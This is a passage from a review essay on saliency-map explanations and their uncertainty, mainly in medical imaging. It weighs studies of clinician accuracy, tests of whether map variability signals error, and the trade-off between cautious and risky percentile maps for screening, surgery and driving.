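Ignoring the faulty maps was also reasonable in this experiment. The same network produced the age estimates whichever map people saw, so a bad map did not mean a bad estimate. One participant wrote that the system was poor at recognizing faces, but went along with it because the ages sounded mostly right. People can check an age against their own impression of a face. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the suspicious maps came with bad predictions, and clinicians became less accurate by following those predictions. That study is therefore stronger evidence that people miss warning signs in a map.

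Other researchers have questioned whether technical scores can replace tests with people. Stefanowski describes an experiment by Guidotti in which a high fidelity score did not guarantee a correct explanation. Some methods missed relevant features or gave them the wrong weights. In such cases, a technical score is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, let alone its usefulness to people.

Some studies instead test whether an explanation helps people predict the model's answer for a new input. Kayser and colleagues cite Colin and colleagues' 2022 paper *What I cannot predict, I do not understand* as an example. They consider this test a close measure of a model's transparency, but of limited use in radiology, where predictions are highly nuanced. People who can predict a model's answers may also be unable to tell when those answers are wrong. For example, a radiologist might learn that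 a model reports pneumonia whenever a certain shadow appears, but still not know which of those shadows are pneumonia.

Asking people which explanation they like is easier, but it measures something different. Kayser and colleagues cite work by Hase and colleagues (2020) in which people's preferences did not correlate with how well they could predict the model's output. Stefanowski reports a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for pictures of animals, and their choices were linked to the features they already considered important, such as an elephant's trunk or a tiger's stripes. They may have preferred maps that agreed with them, as the radiologists in the prostate pilot did.

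### When maps do help

The strongest reply to the sceptics is that some well-designed comparisons favour saliency maps. The experiment by Senoner and colleagues found a gain of 4.7 percentage points, and its design isolates the map's contribution, unlike many of the positive studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review. Two small gains also favour the maps, 0.8 points for the neurosurgeons and 1.5 points for Jabbour's clinicians with the ordinary model, though both could be due to chance.

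A map's usefulness also depends on the task. A map can direct attention to something a person has overlooked, so it should help more with finding a small lesion than with identifying a visible one. This would fit the results of Senoner and colleagues, whose radiologists looked for lung lesions, and of Jin and colleagues, whose neurosurgeons graded tumours. However, the two studies also used different models, maps and participants, so the task may not explain their different results.

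Expertise may matter for the same reason. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which doctors reviewed X-rays with and without marks that explained the advice. The 117 doctors from internal and emergency medicine were more accurate with the marks, while the 106 radiologists showed no clear benefit. But the evidence for a difference between the groups is weak, because the first result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.042) and the second was fairly close to significance (p = 0.12).

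The design of the map also affects accuracy. In Famiglini and colleagues' study of 16 clinicians, maps computed from earlier layers of the network, which pick up simpler features, led to higher accuracy than maps from later layers. Liu and colleagues tested, at three hospitals, a system that grades narrowed neck arteries and gives real-time explanations. Ud Din and colleagues report that it improved diagnosis significantly. A sceptic who relies on Carlile's emergency department study has to account for the apparent benefit of explanations in Liu's study.

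Some positive results are less informative than they look. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. A display that only made people follow advice more often would have produced the same result, as with suppression in the wine study.

Sceptics can also object to saliency maps while accepting that other explanations help. Cabitza and colleagues showed 16 readers similar past cases instead of a map, and the readers' accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Mertes and colleagues randomly assigned 118 people without medical expertise to see either saliency maps or counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that would have changed the model's answer. The counterfactual group understood the model better, was more satisfied with the explanations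 and trusted the system more. Hamm and colleagues reported that seven radiologists scored prostate scans better with explanations based on clinical concepts. These studies are few and mostly small, and the one by Mertes and colleagues is weak evidence of how doctors would respond.

Overall, the evidence suggests that when the model is right, a saliency map may add a little to what people gain from its answer, with larger gains in some search tasks. But clinicians rarely seem to notice from the map that the model is wrong. A display of uncertainty would therefore have to alert people to bad advice, which ordinary maps mostly fail to do.

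### Where the three views part

Showing the uncertainty of a saliency map can help people trust the AI correctly only if maps vary more when something is wrong. In that case, the variability is a useful warning that smoothing would remove. Otherwise, the error bars just give people more to read, and smoothing the map loses nothing useful.

Advocates of showing uncertainty also have to choose which regions a map should highlight. Highlighting only high-confidence regions may leave out evidence a doctor needs, but adding less certain ones may lead her to check healthy tissue, and it isn't obvious which mistake does more harm.

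Sceptics would rather give people a well-tested figure for the model's confidence. If people have that figure, the case for saliency maps that show their uncertainty is much weaker unless the maps improve decisions beyond what the figure achieves alone.

Finally, people need time to use the information. In Kayser and colleagues' study, participants spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray without an explanation and 39.6 seconds with an ordinary saliency map. A radiologist can usually spare those 3.6 seconds, but often a driver who may have to brake can't.

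## Does high variability mean the map is wrong?

Telling a radiologist that a saliency map is unstable helps her only if unstable maps are wrong more often than stable ones. A map can be wrong in two ways. It may incorrectly show what the network relied on, which calls for a better explanation method. Or it may correctly show that the network relied on the wrong thing, such as a chest drain, in which case the network needs retraining.

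### Stable or unstable, right or wrong

Stability and correctness can combine in four ways. In the table, a map is right if it marks what the network used and that was a sound basis for the network's output.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | The cautious map of a cat photograph keeps the eyes and nose | The cautious map of a horse photograph keeps a watermark |
| Unstable | Sampled networks recognise the same electrical fault by different genuine signs | LIME masks too few copies of an image and marks different patches on each run |

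The cat and the horse come from Bykov and colleagues. The electrical fault comes from Chen, Yu and Muttaqi's *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026). Their networks identify disturbances in mains voltage, and one signal contained both a sag (a temporary dip) and a flicker (a repeated fluctuation). Three sampled networks correctly identified both. Their maps differed on whether the sag, the flicker or both had led to the answer, but each map may be accurate for its own network.

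Variability can't settle whether a map is right because it measures how far the maps lie from one another, not how far they lie from the truth. For one network and one pixel, the two are related by

average squared error = (average relevance − true relevance)² + variance

where the true relevance is how much the network actually relied on the pixel. Suppose it ignored the pixel, so the true relevance is 0. One explanation method gives the pixel 0.6 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so its error is 0.36 + 0.01 = 0.37. Another gives it 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and has an error of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The steadier method has almost four times the error, but a display of variability would make it look more reliable.

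When maps come from different networks, some of their variance reflects real differences in what the networks rely on, not mistakes by the explanation method.

### Scrambling a network on purpose

Researchers can break a network to see whether its maps become more variable. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled a network's weights to see whether its maps changed. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye (2024) adapted this experiment in *Sanity Checks for Explanation Uncertainty* and also looked at the standard deviation across sampled maps.

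Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye propose two tests. In the weight test, they scramble the network's weights one layer at a time, starting with the layer closest to the input, and recompute the standard deviation of the sampled maps after each step. In the label test, they shuffle the answers in the training set and train a new network on them. This network can memorise the shuffled answers but learns nothing that holds for new cases. Both tests destroy the information that a good explanation would show. Valdenegro-Toro and Mulye assume that a correct explanation should have low uncertainty and a wrong one high uncertainty, so they expect the sampled maps to vary more.

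The most complete results come from a network that predicts house prices in California from a table of features. The researchers combined four ways of sampling networks with LIME and with guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back towards the input.

| Sampling method | Guided backpropagation: weight test | Guided backpropagation: label test | LIME: weight test | LIME: label test |
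|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| DropConnect | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Flipout | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Ensemble | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Seven of the 16 results are passes, and only the ensemble passed every test. With Flipout, uncertainty consistently fell as the researchers scrambled more layers, so a display based on it would have made a scrambled network look more reliable than a working one.

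They also tested dropout on small photographs, using guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, and counted all four results as passes. But here they measured how similar the uncertainty maps were before and after scrambling, on a scale where 1 means identical. Shuffling the labels lowered the similarity to 0.51 for guided backpropagation and 0.89 for integrated gradients. This shows that the maps changed, but not that uncertainty rose. In their integrated gradients example, scrambling the weights left both the average map and the standard deviation map almost blank. If the colours reflect the values, uncertainty nearly vanished, which is the opposite of what the test requires.

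One possible reason is that scrambling shrinks all the relevance values. Say a pixel starts with an average relevance of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and scrambling reduces both to 0.02. The standard deviation has fallen by a factor of five, but its ratio to the average has risen from 0.2 to 1. Whether the method passes then depends on whether the developer looks at the standard deviation or the ratio.

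Even the ensemble's passing every test is limited evidence. The tests show that variability can separate a working network from a ruined one, but a radiologist needs to know which maps from a working network are wrong. The label test also provides little evidence about whether maps misreport what a network relies on, because a network trained on shuffled labels really does rely on meaningless details, and a map that marks them is accurate.

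### How noise reaches the map

Chiaburu, Bießmann and Haußer (2025), in *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI*, examined whether maps vary by the amount one would expect when the input or the weights change slightly. They estimated the variance in two ways. The Monte Carlo estimate adds random noise many times, recomputes the map each time and measures how much the maps differ. The first-order estimate changes each pixel or weight once by a tiny amount, records the effect on the map and extrapolates:

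variance of the map ≈ σ² J Jᵀ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and J is a table of how much each relevance value changes per unit change in each pixel or weight. If a relevance value rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in one pixel, noise with σ = 0.01 in that pixel gives the relevance value a standard deviation of 0.03. To compare methods that use different scales, Chiaburu and colleagues sum the variances of all the relevance values, then divide by the number of values and by the squared length of the original map.

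They tried five explanation methods on a network that reads handwritten digits and one that predicts cars' fuel consumption, with noise from 0.000001 to 0.5. When they added noise to the weights, the two estimates agreed for all five methods on both tasks. This is encouraging for percentile maps, which also depend on varying the weights. But they added noise only to the last layer, which has 640 weights in the digit network and 64 in the fuel network.

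Noise in the input gave less orderly results. Occlusion, which covers part of the input and records how the output changes, matched the forecast on both tasks, but the four gradient-based methods did not match it on the digits. According to the formula, cutting the noise from 0.01 to 0.000001 should divide the variance by 100 million. Instead, the variance stopped falling once the noise dropped below a certain level, so the maps differed considerably even when the images were almost identical. On the car data, two of these methods showed no variance for small amounts of noise.

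The likely cause is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component that outputs zero below a threshold and rises in a straight line above it. A network made of these units is linear in pieces. Within a piece the gradient is constant, so a map that shows only the gradient doesn't change with noise. At the border between two pieces the gradient jumps. When Chiaburu and colleagues removed the ReLU from the digit network, the unexplained variance disappeared. For these methods, zero variability may only mean that the input lies well inside one piece, and high variability that it lies close to a border.

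The researchers conclude that explanation methods often fail to propagate uncertainty reliably. They used small networks and averaged over only ten inputs per task, so the failure rate may differ in medical systems. They suggest that developers could report a map's uncertainty with confidence when the two estimates agree. Agreement shows that the developer has measured the variability well, but the map could still be wrong. For example, both estimates would give zero variance under weight noise for a method that ignored the weights entirely, even if its map were wrong.

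More sampling does not close this gap. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) splits the error in an estimated distribution of maps into two parts. One comes from drawing too few networks, and the other from drawing them from an approximation of the true posterior. Drawing more networks reduces only the first part, and even an exact distribution would contain maps that misrepresent the networks if the explanation method was faulty.

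### A watermark that nearly every network used

The horse photographs are the clearest case of a stable map that reveals a bad strategy. The map still marked the watermark at the 5th percentile, and in one photograph the network relied with similar certainty on the rider. Researchers call this a "clever Hans" strategy, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its master.

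This certainty helps an auditor check the network before anyone uses it. A watermark highlighted in a single map could be an accident of the explanation method or of one training run. If at least 95% of the sampled maps highlight it, the auditor has good evidence that the network uses it systematically. She can then erase the watermark from some photographs, add it to pictures of other animals, and see whether the answers change. The rider is a harder case because people do ride horses, but she can also test the network on horses without riders.

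A user judging a single answer could misread the same map. It shows that nearly all the sampled networks rely on the marked region, but the user may take this to mean that the answer is very likely correct. If someone added the watermark to a photograph of a cow and the network classified it as a horse, the watermark would probably look just as certain on the map.

A radiologist would recognise a watermark as irrelevant, but she may miss a subtler clue, such as a difference in contrast between two scanners, particularly if it affects the part of the lung where she expects to find disease. A map that looks certain would then seem to confirm the network's mistake. The auditor has a better chance of catching the mistake because she can compare hundreds of patients and repeat the test with the contrast equalised.

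### Where chest X-ray maps miss

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested whether maps mark the disease by comparing them with radiologists' outlines. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, and the researchers compared these outlines with maps from seven saliency methods, using ensembles of 30 networks. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark.

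They measured how much each map overlapped the outline, and the hit rate, which is how often the map's most relevant pixel fell inside the outline. The main comparison covered only X-rays on which the network had correctly detected the finding, so each miss is a case in which the map highlighted the wrong place even though the network's answer was correct.

Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven, but its overlap was on average 26.6% lower than the benchmark radiologists', and its hit rate was 29.4% lower. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate. Compared with the radiologists, Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. Its overlap was higher than theirs for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, and for atelectasis, where part of the lung has collapsed.

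The ensemble's maps overlapped better with the outlines than the best single network's maps did for all ten findings, and had a better hit rate for six. This suggests that some of the error in a single network's map differs from one network to the next and cancels out when the networks are combined, which supports the idea that variability signals error. But the large gap for lung lesions remained even with 30 networks, and much of it probably comes from a weakness they share. Grad-CAM's coarse blobs are too big for a small nodule in every network, so variability between networks would not reveal the problem.

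Saporta and colleagues also found that Grad-CAM located findings better when the model was more confident, so a low confidence score already gives some warning of a misplaced map. But the map can be misplaced even when the network detects a finding well. The network recognised support devices such as tubes and pacemakers very well, with an area under the curve of 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the map's most relevant pixel lay on the device in only 35.7% of cases.

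Either the network had recognised the devices from something nearby, or Grad-CAM had marked the wrong place. Saporta and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether the model or the saliency method is at fault. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) raises the same doubt about two networks tested on brain tumours. Both were right on over 94% of pituitary tumours, but the point marked as most relevant lay on the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Radiologists' outlines can show that a map misses the target, but not whether the network or the saliency method is responsible.

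### How well medical maps repeat

The largest recent test of repeatability used electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks from different random starting points for each of nine diagnoses and explained them with 12 methods. All the networks performed well, but the correlation between the maps of retrained copies averaged only 0.52, where 1 means the maps rise and fall together perfectly. Even for a normal heart rhythm, which should depend on only a few parts of the recording, the correlation was 0.57.

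Arends and colleagues then checked whether the networks relied on the marked parts. They replaced the most relevant 1% of each recording with values interpolated from the neighbouring data, plus some noise, and repeated this until they had replaced 30%. If a method marks the parts a network relies on, replacing them should make the network's performance fall sharply.

| Method | Correlation between retrained copies | Area under the curve after replacing 30% |
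|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 0.82 | about 0.50 |
| Most other methods | 0.41 to 0.65 | about 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | the most erratic | 0.92 |

SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over several noisy copies of the recording, was the most stable method and the best at identifying the parts the networks relied on. Grad-CAM varied most from case to case, and the networks still performed well without the parts it marked. This supports a link between stability and faithfulness across methods, but it doesn't show that SmoothGrad's least stable maps are the wrong ones.

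SmoothGrad also had a flaw. Its maps still somewhat resembled the originals after the researchers scrambled an entire network, as did the maps from plain gradients and guided backpropagation. Part of these methods' stability may therefore come from the shape of the heartbeat rather than from the network. A method that always marked the tallest spike would be very stable, and often right because that spike matters for several diagnoses.

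This casts doubt on an earlier result by Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro, who found that guided backpropagation gave explanations with low uncertainty. Some of that low uncertainty could come from the same insensitivity to the weights, although their study used photographs and house prices instead of ECGs.

The design of the network also affects how well maps repeat. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared networks that diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, after training on different parts of a set of retinal photographs. For two common designs, the median correlation between maps from different training runs was generally between 0 and 0.25, and it was higher for two others. A hospital could not use one cutoff for "too unstable" across every product it buys, because with some designs the warning would appear on nearly every image, including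 those with good maps.

### The test that would settle it

Researchers can answer this question by measuring the variability and error of each map across many images, using one network design and one explanation method. If variability is a useful warning, the more variable maps should have larger errors. A simple score is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong map is more variable than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 means that variability separates wrong maps from right ones no better than chance, and 1 means that it separates them perfectly.

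For example, suppose two wrong maps have variabilities of 0.3 and 0.6, and three right ones have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Pairing each wrong map with each right one gives six pairs. The wrong map is more variable in five of them, so the score is 5/6, or 0.83.

The two kinds of error need different measurements. Researchers can detect misreporting by removing the marked region from the image and measuring how much the output changes, or by training a network on a planted clue so that they know what it uses. To detect reliance on the wrong thing, they also need an expert to say where the disease is. They should also compare findings of similar size, because small lesions might produce maps that are both misplaced and variable, and a radiologist can already see that a lesion is small.

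Some studies come close to answering this question. Chen and colleagues found that maps of voltage signals varied more with added noise, when the signals came from real equipment instead of the simulations used for training, and when several disturbances occurred together. All three conditions make a signal harder to read, but the result, which the researchers present as descriptive, does not establish that the most variable maps were the misplaced ones. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) describes tests on ten datasets of whether explanations are less robust when a model is more uncertain, but a robust explanation can still be wrong.

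When Schwab and Karlen introduced CXPlain, they reported that its uncertainty estimates correlated strongly with how accurately it estimated the importance of features in new data. This is good evidence that high variability can be a sign that an explanation misreports what the model relies on, at least for a method that learns its explanations from examples. It isn't evidence that variability can reveal when a diagnostic network relies on the wrong clue, because an explanation that marked that clue would be accurate.

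Even with a reliable warning about the map, a doctor might not know when the diagnosis is wrong. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compared eight ways of explaining models that answer questions about images. One test restores the parts of the input in order of relevance and measures how quickly the model's answer returns. On one set of questions, the best method scored 0.603 when the answer was right and 0.591 when it was wrong, so its explanations were about equally faithful in both cases. A study of explanation uncertainty therefore also has to record whether each answer was correct, because a stable, faithful map of a wrong diagnosis can mislead a doctor.

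## Maps that show too little and maps that show too much

A developer who wants to show doctors the uncertainty of a saliency map has to choose a percentile. A low percentile gives a cautious map, with only the regions that nearly all the sampled networks mark, while a high one gives a risky map that adds regions only a few networks mark strongly.

The names "cautious" and "risky" are easy to misread. A cautious map leaves out uncertain areas, such as a shadow that a cautious doctor would scan again. It rarely marks anything irrelevant but may omit something that matters, so a risky map, which includes uncertain areas, may be safer for screening.

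The researchers' advice has varied. In 2020, *How Much Can I Trust You?* suggested that the 5th-percentile map might help in more critical fields, such as pathology. A year later, Bykov and colleagues recommended high percentiles for screening tissue samples. Both recommendations can be right because pathologists do more than one job, but a developer who had read only the first paper might give a screening clinic the wrong map.

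### Marking the object or covering it

Bykov and colleagues measured the difference on handwritten digits placed over photographs. They knew which pixels belonged to the digit, so they could score each map in two ways. One score is the share of positive relevance that lies on the object:

relevance mass accuracy = positive relevance on the object / all positive relevance

This score falls when the map marks the background, but not when it leaves out most of the object. A map with a single red pixel would score a perfect 1 if that pixel lay on the digit.

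The other score, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen pixel from the digit has higher relevance than a randomly chosen pixel from the background. It is high only if most of the digit has higher relevance than most of the background, and random maps score about 0.5.

The table gives averages over 10,000 test images, with relevance mass first and AUC second. In the combined map, each pixel's colour shows how many sampled maps mark it.

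| Map | Ensemble | Laplace approximation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 | 0.25 / 0.50 |
| Ordinary, from one network | – | 0.85 / 0.54 | 0.92 / 0.53 |
| Average | 0.94 / 0.50 | 0.85 / 0.50 | 0.91 / 0.51 |
| Cautious (5th percentile) | 0.9999 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.15 | 0.99 / 0.17 |
| Risky (95th percentile) | 0.77 / 0.88 | 0.70 / 0.86 | 0.87 / 0.86 |
| Combined | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.79 / 0.78 | 0.94 / 0.71 |

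With the ensemble, nearly everything the cautious map marked was on the digit. The risky map put almost a quarter of its relevance on the background but made the digit stand out much more clearly.

The cautious map's AUC of 0.16 means that most digit pixels ranked below most background pixels, not that the map covered 16% of the digit. A blank map would score 0.5, because every pair of pixels would tie. The digit pixels probably ranked lower because the networks disagreed more about them than about the background. For example, a digit pixel and a background pixel might both have relevance that follows a bell curve around 0 across the networks, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.03. Their 5th percentiles would be about −0.49 and −0.05, so the digit pixel would rank lower. Their 95th percentiles would be about +0.49 and +0.05, so the digit pixel would rank higher.

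The measured scores fit this account. For all three ways of sampling networks, the cautious and risky AUCs add up to between 1.01 and 1.03, and the average map scores about 0.5. Much of the risky map's high AUC may therefore come from marking where relevance varies most between networks, which in this task was on the digit. On a scan, relevance might vary just as much over a rib or a scar.

The cautious map also had a problem with the Laplace approximation. Its relevance mass averaged 0.78 with a standard deviation of 0.41, which is almost the largest possible for scores between 0 and 1 with that average. A standard deviation that large arises only when nearly every score is close to 0 or 1, so about a fifth of these maps must have scored close to 0, most likely because they contained no positive relevance.

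*How Much Can I Trust You?* tested its maps by replacing the most relevant pixels first, much as Arends and colleagues did with ECGs. On 1,000 images of digits, the cautious 5th-percentile map identified the most important pixels better than the ordinary map did, up to about the first 12% of pixels. The result was similar for 300 photographs. A cautious map therefore suits someone who wants to know the network's main clues, but not someone who has to find every lesion.

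### Slides of lung cancer

For lung tissue, Bykov and colleagues compared the maps with cancerous areas that pathologists had annotated:

| Map | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.653 |
| 1st percentile | 0.596 |
| 5th percentile | 0.614 |
| 25th percentile | 0.654 |
| 50th percentile | 0.682 |
| 75th percentile | 0.703 |
| 95th percentile | 0.718 |
| 99th percentile | 0.720 |

The AUC rises with every step, though hardly at all after the 95th percentile. The standard deviations are all near 0.17, more than twice the gap between the ordinary map and the best one. They measure how much scores vary between images, not the uncertainty in the averages. The 99th-percentile map may still do worse than the ordinary map on many images. If the two maps' scores on an image were unrelated, the 99th-percentile map would score higher on only about 61% of images. The true share is probably higher, because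 an image that gets a low score with one map is likely to get a low score with the other.

The AUC depends only on how the pixels rank, so a risky map could turn most of a slide red without lowering its score, as long as the cancer was redder than the rest. The researchers did not report the relevance mass for these slides, which would have revealed this excess red, and they scored only images that contained cancer. Their results therefore show that higher percentiles rank cancerous areas above healthy ones more often, but not how much healthy tissue a pathologist would have to recheck or what a risky map marks on a sample without cancer. No pathologist used the maps to make a diagnosis.

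### What a missed lesion costs

The choice between the maps depends on how the harm of a missed lesion compares with the harm of a false region, meaning a marked region with no lesion. Suppose ten scans contain one lesion each. These figures are invented:

| | Lesions marked | Lesions missed | False regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious map | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Risky map | 9 | 1 | 12 |

If a missed lesion costs L and a false region costs F, the cautious map costs 4L + F and the risky map costs L + 12F. The risky map is better when

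L + 12F < 4L + F, which means L / F > 11/3

So the risky map is worth using if missing a lesion is more than about 3.7 times as bad as marking a false region. In general, the threshold is the number of extra false regions divided by the number of extra lesions found.

This assumes that the radiologist finds every lesion the map marks and misses all the others. If she would find half of the unmarked lesions on her own, the risky map helps her find only 1.5 more lesions instead of 3, and the threshold doubles to about 7.3. If the false regions make her so impatient that she dismisses three of the nine real lesions marked on the risky map, she finds six, the same as with the cautious map. The risky map is then worse no matter how much more a missed lesion matters than a false region.

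### Screening, surgery and driving

In screening, most scans are healthy, and a risky map can mark false regions on all of them. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, cites fewer than one cancer per 100 mammograms. Suppose 1,000 scans contain ten lesions, and the false regions per scan are the same as in the example, at 0.1 for the cautious map and 1.2 for the risky one. The risky map still finds three more lesions but adds 1,100 false regions, so the threshold rises from 3.7 to about 367.

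Finding a cancer that would otherwise be missed may well justify 367 false regions if a radiologist can dismiss each one in a few seconds, but it's much less likely to if many of them lead to a biopsy. Whether Bykov and colleagues are right to advise high percentiles for screening therefore depends on what happens after the map marks a region. A hospital could also avoid most of the false regions by showing maps only for scans that the model has flagged.

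Before surgery, the doctors already know about the suspicious spot and want to confirm it. A false region elsewhere in the lung could lead to another biopsy or the removal of healthy tissue. If they consider a false region half as bad as a missed lesion, the ratio is 2, which is below 3.7, so the cautious map is better. But a surgeon also needs to know how far the tumour extends, and a map that leaves out the tumour's uncertain edges could lead her to remove too little.

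A driving display can fail in the same two ways. Suppose a car brakes for a pedestrian, and 80 of 100 sampled networks rely on the pedestrian while the other 20 rely on the brake lights of the car ahead. The 5th-percentile map leaves the pedestrian out. The driver may think the car hasn't detected the pedestrian and take over when it is already braking. If she uses the display to decide where to look, she may not notice the pedestrian herself.

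A risky map would mark the pedestrian, but it might also mark a dozen parked cars, signs and shadows. If the driver needed 0.3 seconds to check each of these 12 harmless marks, her car would travel 50 metres in the meantime at 50 km/h. One extra mark would hardly matter, but twelve could use up the time she needs to brake. The harm from a false region therefore depends on how many others there are, although the formula treats it as constant.

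### Clean maps and missed regions

A sparse map can look more certain than the model is. The viewer sees one sharp region on a clear background, with no sign of what the developer filtered out. Rescaling each map to its own maximum makes this worse.

Some technical measures give sparse maps like these higher scores. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanations for systems that detect objects in images, describes a sparsity score that divides the highest relevance in a map by the average. If 100 of 10,000 pixels have a relevance of 1 and the rest have 0, the average is 0.01 and the score is 100. If 2,000 pixels have a relevance of 1, the score is 5. The survey treats a high score as a sign of a clear explanation and links it to users' understanding and trust. But the 100-pixel map would score higher even if it left out most of the lesions.

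Nobody appears to have tested whether people make better decisions with cautious or risky saliency maps. The closest experiment is in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), which showed 90 lay people Grad-CAM maps of photographs in which an outline marked the object. Each participant saw nine views of the same map with different cut-offs or colour ranges and picked those that captured the object well.

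Participants were more tolerant of maps that showed too much than of maps that showed too little. They accepted an average of 3.59 of the nine views when a map covered at least three quarters of the object but had no more than a quarter of its area on it. They accepted 2.41 when the map lay mostly on the object but covered little of it. However, they accepted fewer views when the relevance was scattered, especially if the map also covered too much. A risky map of a scan could easily be scattered and cover too much.

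These participants could see the object's outline, so they knew what a sparse map had left out. A radiologist looking for an unknown lesion has no such outline and may find the sparse map convincing. The experiment also measured whether a map seemed to fit, not whether people made better decisions with it.

More evidence comes from computer-aided detection, older software that marks possible signs of cancer on mammograms. Its marks show suspicious tissue and do not explain a model's output, so applying this evidence to saliency maps is conjecture. But a radiologist may treat an unmarked area the same way on both kinds of image.

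Several studies suggest that software can do harm when it fails to mark a lesion. Patient Care Online reports a study by Taplin and colleagues in which the software left some visible lesions unmarked, and radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests for these lesions than when they read without the software. Fierce Healthcare's *Computer-aided detection could hinder image interpretation* describes an experiment by Drew and colleagues in which readers concentrated on the marked areas and spent less time searching elsewhere. Drew and colleagues concluded that marks can create "a sense of certainty" that leads to an incomplete search.

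If cautious saliency maps have the same effect, the cost example understates the harm they do. It counts an unmarked lesion as missed, but the radiologist might have found it without a map.

### Crowded maps and ignored marks

A crowded map can slow people down, although the usual worry is that they learn to ignore it. In *Interpretation time for screening mammography*, Schwartz, Hillis and colleagues (2020) found that each additional mark the software made on a mammogram lengthened the reading time by about 4.35%. At that rate, a mammogram that takes two minutes to read without marks would take almost two and a half with five. The researchers had expected radiologists to disregard the marks when there were many. They analysed 1,832 mammograms, with between 0 and 17 marks each, that ten radiologists had read in their normal work.

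The extra time is evidence that radiologists do not ignore the marks, but not proof, because the researchers could not tell how radiologists spent it. Few of the mammograms had many marks, so the study is also less informative about very crowded ones.

People can also reject most marks and still benefit from them. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks. After they began using the software, they found 19.5% more cancers, while the share of women called back for more tests rose from 6.5% to 7.7%. Users of a risky map also have to look at false marks and dismiss them.

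Crowding an image with marks may also make readers miss abnormalities in the unmarked areas. *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (Zheng et al., 2001) tested seven radiologists on 209 mammogram images, without marks and with four sets of software marks. Each set marked either 90% or 50% of the abnormalities and had either 0.5 or 2 false marks per image. The radiologists did better with the most accurate set than with no marks, but their performance fell as the marks became less accurate. They also missed more abnormalities in unmarked areas when the marks were less accurate, perhaps because the false marks distracted them.

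False marks affected how well radiologists detected masses more than missing marks did, but missing marks had the larger effect on detecting clusters of tiny calcium deposits. If the same is true of saliency maps, one percentile might not suit both kinds of abnormality, even for the same radiologist reading the same mammogram.

A dense overlay can also hide the image. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) points out that marks on a mammogram cover some of the breast tissue, which may interfere with the overall impression that helps readers detect cancer. A risky heatmap would cover far more tissue than a few small marks do, unless the radiologist could switch it off.

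### Who should choose the percentile

*How Much Can I Trust You?* presents the percentile as a way to set the right level of risk for each application. It leaves for later research how to match a "desired risk profile", and it does not settle who should choose the percentile.

With mammography software, the manufacturer often decides by default how readily the system marks a region as abnormal. *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*, a systematic review, notes that these systems can find a very high share of abnormalities if users accept many false marks. The hospital in Schwartz and colleagues' study had left the software on the manufacturer's default setting. A manufacturer can measure how many lesions each setting misses, but it doesn't know how common the disease is among a particular hospital's patients or what a false mark leads to there.

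Zhao, Li and Berger would leave value judgements to the display's designer. They built a prototype in which the designer moves a slider to change the map and sees a prediction of how likely people are to accept it. This could help designers avoid confusing displays. But a designer who picked the setting with the highest predicted acceptance would get a map that looks right to people, which might not help them miss fewer lesions.

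A slider would let each radiologist adapt the map to the patient. But she could also move it until the map matched what she already believed, much as one woman in the wine study used the ± figures to defend her opinion. A driver has no time to adjust a slider, so the car manufacturer would have to choose the setting in advance.

A percentile is a poor way to specify which map to show. In the digit experiment, the 5th-percentile map stayed on the digit far more reliably with an ensemble than with the Laplace approximation. A hospital that asked for "the 5th percentile" could therefore get a very different map after a software update. The hospital would do better to specify how many missed lesions and false regions it can accept, and have the manufacturer find a percentile that meets those limits on the hospital's own scans. They would have to repeat this whenever the network or the sampling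 method changed.

### Showing both maps

A hospital could avoid choosing between the maps by showing both, as Bykov and colleagues propose. In the cost example, everything on the cautious map also appears on the risky one, so a display could show two layers:

| Layer | Lesions | False regions | Share that are lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both maps | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Only on the risky map | 3 | 11 | 21% |

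The radiologist would know to take the first layer seriously and expect to dismiss most of the second. The risky map alone would present all 21 regions as equally worth her time. But if she learns to skip the second layer because nearly four fifths of it is false, she will miss the three lesions there, and the layer will only add clutter to the cautious map.

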